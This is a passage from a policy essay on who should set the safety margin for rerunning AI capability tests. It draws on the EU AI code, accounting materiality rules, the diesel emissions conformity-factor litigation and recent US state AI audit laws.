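The EU code relies on this knowledge. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and apply a "safety margin" before deciding whether the risk from each model is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues want the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to reflect three kinds of uncertainty. The model may improve after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, because of weak elicitation or for reasons that made similar assessments inaccurate in the past.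 Attackers may get around the safeguards.

This margin covers more than a guard band for chance does. A developer might add 3 points for weak elicitation and 2 for later improvement, which would lower the acceptance limit from 44.2% to 39.2%. Another developer might add nothing and keep 44.2%. Both would have to justify their choice, but the code doesn't set a figure for either.

The developer reports the margin to the EU's AI Office before release, along with the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw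 a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Office could reject a company's margin, but it would have no figure to compare the margin with when arguing that it wasn't "appropriate".

This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the developer gains from a narrow margin. Companies have long judged whether their own accounting errors are material, and the record isn't encouraging. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson) examines letters between US companies and the SEC. In most of the cases reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded the traditional limit of 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in several periods. These companies had drawn the SEC's attention, so they may not be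 typical. Some may also have been right, since even a small error is a large percentage of earnings that are close to zero. But the 5% limit evidently didn't restrain managers much once they had an error to explain.

In their 1999 accounting bulletin, SEC staff warned that investors would probably care about a practice that left all earnings figures subject to a "management-directed margin of misstatement".

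A developer is less likely to tailor the margin to the result if it has to choose the margin before testing. The EU code requires a company to confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release, but by then the company will usually have many of its scores. If it changes the framework, it must record how and why in a log, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days. The Office could therefore see that a company had narrowed its margin after a worrying result. A stricter rule would make the company file the margin before it ran the tests.

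### Evaluators

Financial auditors choose their own margin. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets out the procedure in *AS 2105*. The auditor first sets a materiality level, as a specific amount, for the financial statements as a whole. It then sets lower levels for any items where a smaller error would matter to investors, such as business with a director's relatives. Finally, it sets a "tolerable misstatement" for each account, which must be lower still because several small errors could add up to a material one.

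An AI evaluator could work the same way. Suppose a release decision depends on the average of three hacking tests, and the evaluator thinks that understating the average by 6 points would matter. If it tolerated 6 points on each test, the average could be 6 points too low without any test exceeding its tolerance. A tolerance of 4 points per test would leave some room for errors that the reruns missed.

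Auditors need the figure to plan their work, which is a good reason to let them choose it. The same reason applies to evaluators, who need the margin to plan a rerun. With both error rates at 5%, as before, each run needs about 540 fresh tasks if the smallest difference that matters is 10 points, and about 1,500 if it is 6 points. An evaluator working for a fixed fee therefore has a reason to choose 10 points.

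Financial auditors, however, can't set the threshold for materiality freely, because they have to estimate what would matter to investors. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the reasonable investor. A law could provide one by treating a gap between the reported score and the rerun as material if it would probably change the safeguards that a regulator required.

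Auditors must also consider errors found in previous years and their causes. An evaluator who did the same could narrow the tolerance for a developer whose earlier reported scores had been too low.

But evaluators depend on developers, which could influence the margin they choose. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Suppose one evaluator would question any gap above 6.4 points in Case A, and another only gaps above 9.7. Both limits are defensible, but only the first evaluator would investigate the actual gap of 7. A developer free to choose would hire the second, which would soon give the first a reason to relax its limit.

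Companies pay their financial auditors too, but US law requires listed companies to have an audit, and the PCAOB can discipline the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for AI auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and auditing would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. One possibility is a levy on all developers, which a public body would use to hire evaluators.

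Appendix 3.5 of the EU code requires independent outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own teams, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" or the developer can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and if they reach their conclusions free from its control. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one company would struggle to meet that definition.

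The evaluators must know the relevant risk well, have experience testing models, and protect confidential information. The developer must give them past test results, enough computing power for repeated runs, enough time, and adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Under the code, enough time means at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission.

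These conditions would remove many of the causes of a weak rerun. But Appendix 3.5 doesn't specifically require evaluators to repeat the developer's own tests, and it has no rule for cases where two scores differ. If a developer searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, it must consider the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This presumably calls for a wider margin, but the developer decides how much wider.

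After a model's release, the code gives some evaluators more freedom. Developers must offer free access to an adequate number of evaluators, and may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These evaluators could choose their own tolerances and publish any gap that exceeded them, but people would already be using the model.

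### Regulators and legislatures

A public authority can set the same margin for every company, and it has no commercial stake in the result. The European Union set such a margin for pollution from diesel cars, and three cities challenged it in court.

The Euro 6 standard limits a diesel car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that on the road, the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times that limit. The laboratory test didn't represent real driving well, and some cars had illegal systems that reduced their pollution controls outside the test. The EU therefore added a road test using portable equipment.

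Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, so the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor". The factor changed several times:

| Stage | Factor | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | None | 80 mg/km |
| Temporary factor for road tests, from 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Final factor as first adopted, due in 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Final factor as revised in 2018 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
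| Euro 6e, adopted in 2022 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

Giechaskiel and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, trace the 1.5 to an initial estimate by scientists at its research centre that portable equipment could add up to 30% to the measurement uncertainty. Permitted instrument errors accounted for 10 percentage points, and gradual drift in the gas analyser during a test for the other 20. The margin rose to 50% to allow for faster drift and larger engines. By this account, measurement uncertainty justified 40 of the extra 88 milligrams under the temporary factor, and the other 48 gave manufacturers an easier start. Courthouse News reports that the Commission had given in to industry pressure.

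Estimating the uncertainty also involved a choice about who bears the risk. In a 2017 review, the scientists added some of the possible errors instead of combining them with the usual square-root formula, which would have given a smaller total. (Two independent errors of 10% and 3% combine to 10.4% under the formula but to 13% if added.) They did this so that those errors alone would not put any car over the limit. This protects manufacturers from false alarms but lets through more cars that are actually over the limit. The review put the margin between 24% and 43%, depending on assumptions about drift, and the Commission chose 43%.

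Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the relaxed road-test limits and won in December 2018. According to *Press Release No 198/18* (2018) from the General Court of the European Union, the court held that the Commission had no power to amend the 80-milligram limit because it was an essential element of the underlying law. The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, one this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard. It annulled the relaxed limits but kept them in force temporarily to avoid legal uncertainty.

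The Commission then asked the EU's legislature to restore the factors. DieselNet's *EU* reports that the European Parliament wanted to abolish the allowance by the end of September 2022, and that the Council, which represents the member states, replied that the equipment was still too inaccurate. Parliament and the Council had not agreed by April 2021, almost two years after the proposal.

In January 2022 the EU's highest court set aside the 2018 judgment, against the opinion of its own adviser. It ruled that the relaxed limits did not directly concern the cities, because the law governed the approval and sale of cars and left cities free to restrict where people drove them. The court therefore dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 2/22*, 2022) and did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to relax the limits.

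An AI regulator could change a capability threshold in the same way. If a law sets the threshold at 50% and an agency adds a 10% allowance for measurement error in the developer's favour, the effective threshold becomes 55% without a vote in the legislature. A factor of 1.5 would raise it to 75%. To prevent this, the legislature could specify the direction and maximum size of any allowance. If it wants to give companies time to adapt, it can say so instead of calling the extra room measurement uncertainty.

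The diesel case also shows why it helps to leave the final figure out of the statute. Better equipment and regular reviews brought the allowance down from 50% to 10%, while the legislature spent years disagreeing about it. AI tests change faster than exhaust analysers, so a legislature could fix the accepted risk of false clearance, which needn't change with each new test, and let a technical body recalculate the margin.

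It would also need to decide who can challenge that body. The cities represented residents who breathed the exhaust, but they had no standing to sue. A manufacturer whose car was refused approval presumably would have had standing, so the legal pressure on the margin came mostly from manufacturers.

### Standards bodies and the people at risk

Under ILAC-G8, guidance from an international organisation for laboratory accreditation, the recipient of a statement of conformity bears the risk of a wrong decision. It seems to follow that the recipient should choose how much risk to accept, while the laboratory measures and reports the uncertainty. For example, a builder who orders tests on steel beams can ask for a wide guard band because the builder will be responsible if the beams fail.

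In AI, the developer usually orders the test and receives the result, but a false clearance would mostly harm people who never see the report. They can't negotiate a guard band, so somebody has to set one for them. A government that buys the model could set it for its own uses, and a regulator could set it for the public.

Insurers are another candidate because they lose money when a model causes damage, but a policy normally limits how much they pay. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard costs $10 million and a false clearance causes $10 billion of damage, of which the insurer pays $100 million. If the insurer compared the cost of the safeguard only with its own payout, it would accept a probability of up to 9% that the model is above the threshold. Counting all the damage would reduce this to 0.1%, and the acceptance limit on the invented test would fall from 45.3% to 39.1%.

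A standards body could write one method for calculating uncertainty that every developer and evaluator would use, so that they don't argue after each rerun about how to handle related tasks or repeated attempts. It would be less suited to setting the accepted risk, which the OIML's measurement guide leaves to business or policy. Companies often help write the technical standards they will have to follow. They contribute knowledge that the committee needs, but they also have a stake in the size of the margin.

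Brundage and colleagues propose combining private auditing with public oversight. Private auditors, some of them nonprofits, would check developers' claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. An "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The plan is meant to avoid relying on companies to assess themselves, or on governments to have all the necessary expertise and speed. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain business from the plan, though they also know how such work is done.

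A body modelled closely on the PCAOB might not set a numerical tolerance at all, since *AS 2105* explains how auditors should choose a materiality level but leaves the amount to them. That makes sense for auditing because every company's accounts are different. Capability tests are easier to standardise because several developers may run the same test against similar thresholds, so the oversight body could publish one error rate for all developers.

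Nobody seems to have proposed a full division of the choices for reruns, but the arguments above suggest one. Applied to the combined score in Case A, it might look like this:

| Choice | Who decides | Example in Case A |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk of false clearance | Legislature or regulator | 5%, a multiplier of 1.645 |
| Method for calculating uncertainty | Oversight body | 2.5 points for 400 unrelated tasks |
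| Whether the set-ups are similar enough to combine the runs | Evaluator | Yes, giving 45.5% |
| Allowance for weak elicitation | Developer proposes, evaluator can increase it | 0 points |

The acceptance limit is then 45.9%, and the model passes. If the allowance for weak elicitation were 1 point instead of zero, the limit would be 44.9% and the model would fail. So a regulator that fixed the accepted risk but left the allowance to the developer alone would still let the developer control the result. The evaluator needs the power to increase the allowance, but should have to explain its reasons, because it can't directly measure how much weak elicitation lowers the score either.

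### Audit laws and the White House accord

Recent American laws have moved towards outside checking, but they mostly concern who must be audited. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the new Illinois law adds independent verification to the approach of earlier rules in California and New York, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act.

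The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

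An auditor can check compliance without rerunning a capability test. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), each large developer writes and publishes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and updates it every year. If an auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework, the developer's own margin is the natural standard. A developer whose framework sets no margin could still pass the audit.

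The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. This definition specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not what chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model the state will accept.

The penalties may also be too small to deter a developer from setting the margin too narrowly or ignoring it. Suppose understating a score counted as a violation and earned a developer $10 million. If the developer faced only a $1 million penalty, the deterrence formula would require a 91% chance of catching it. Damage to the company's reputation would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot.

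As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 would have set up a system for enrolling AI auditors. An organisation designated under a law like SB 813 could plausibly set a tolerance in its certification rules.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). If each company chooses its auditor and agrees the scope of the work, these audits will have the same weakness as others that developers commission.

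Published accounts of the Illinois and New York laws, the California bills and the accord do not mention a numerical tolerance for reruns or a duty on anyone to set one. The full texts, or later rules made under them, could still include either.

A separate federal framework might already contain a margin that outsiders can't see. The framework, which resulted from an executive order of 2 June 2026, is voluntary, and the government reviews advanced models under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to the president on 9 September, asks him to publish the framework. The earlier argument for secrecy covered a rerun's tasks and the choice of tests, and it doesn't justify hiding the accepted level of risk. People whom a false clearance might harm can't object to that level unless they know what it is.
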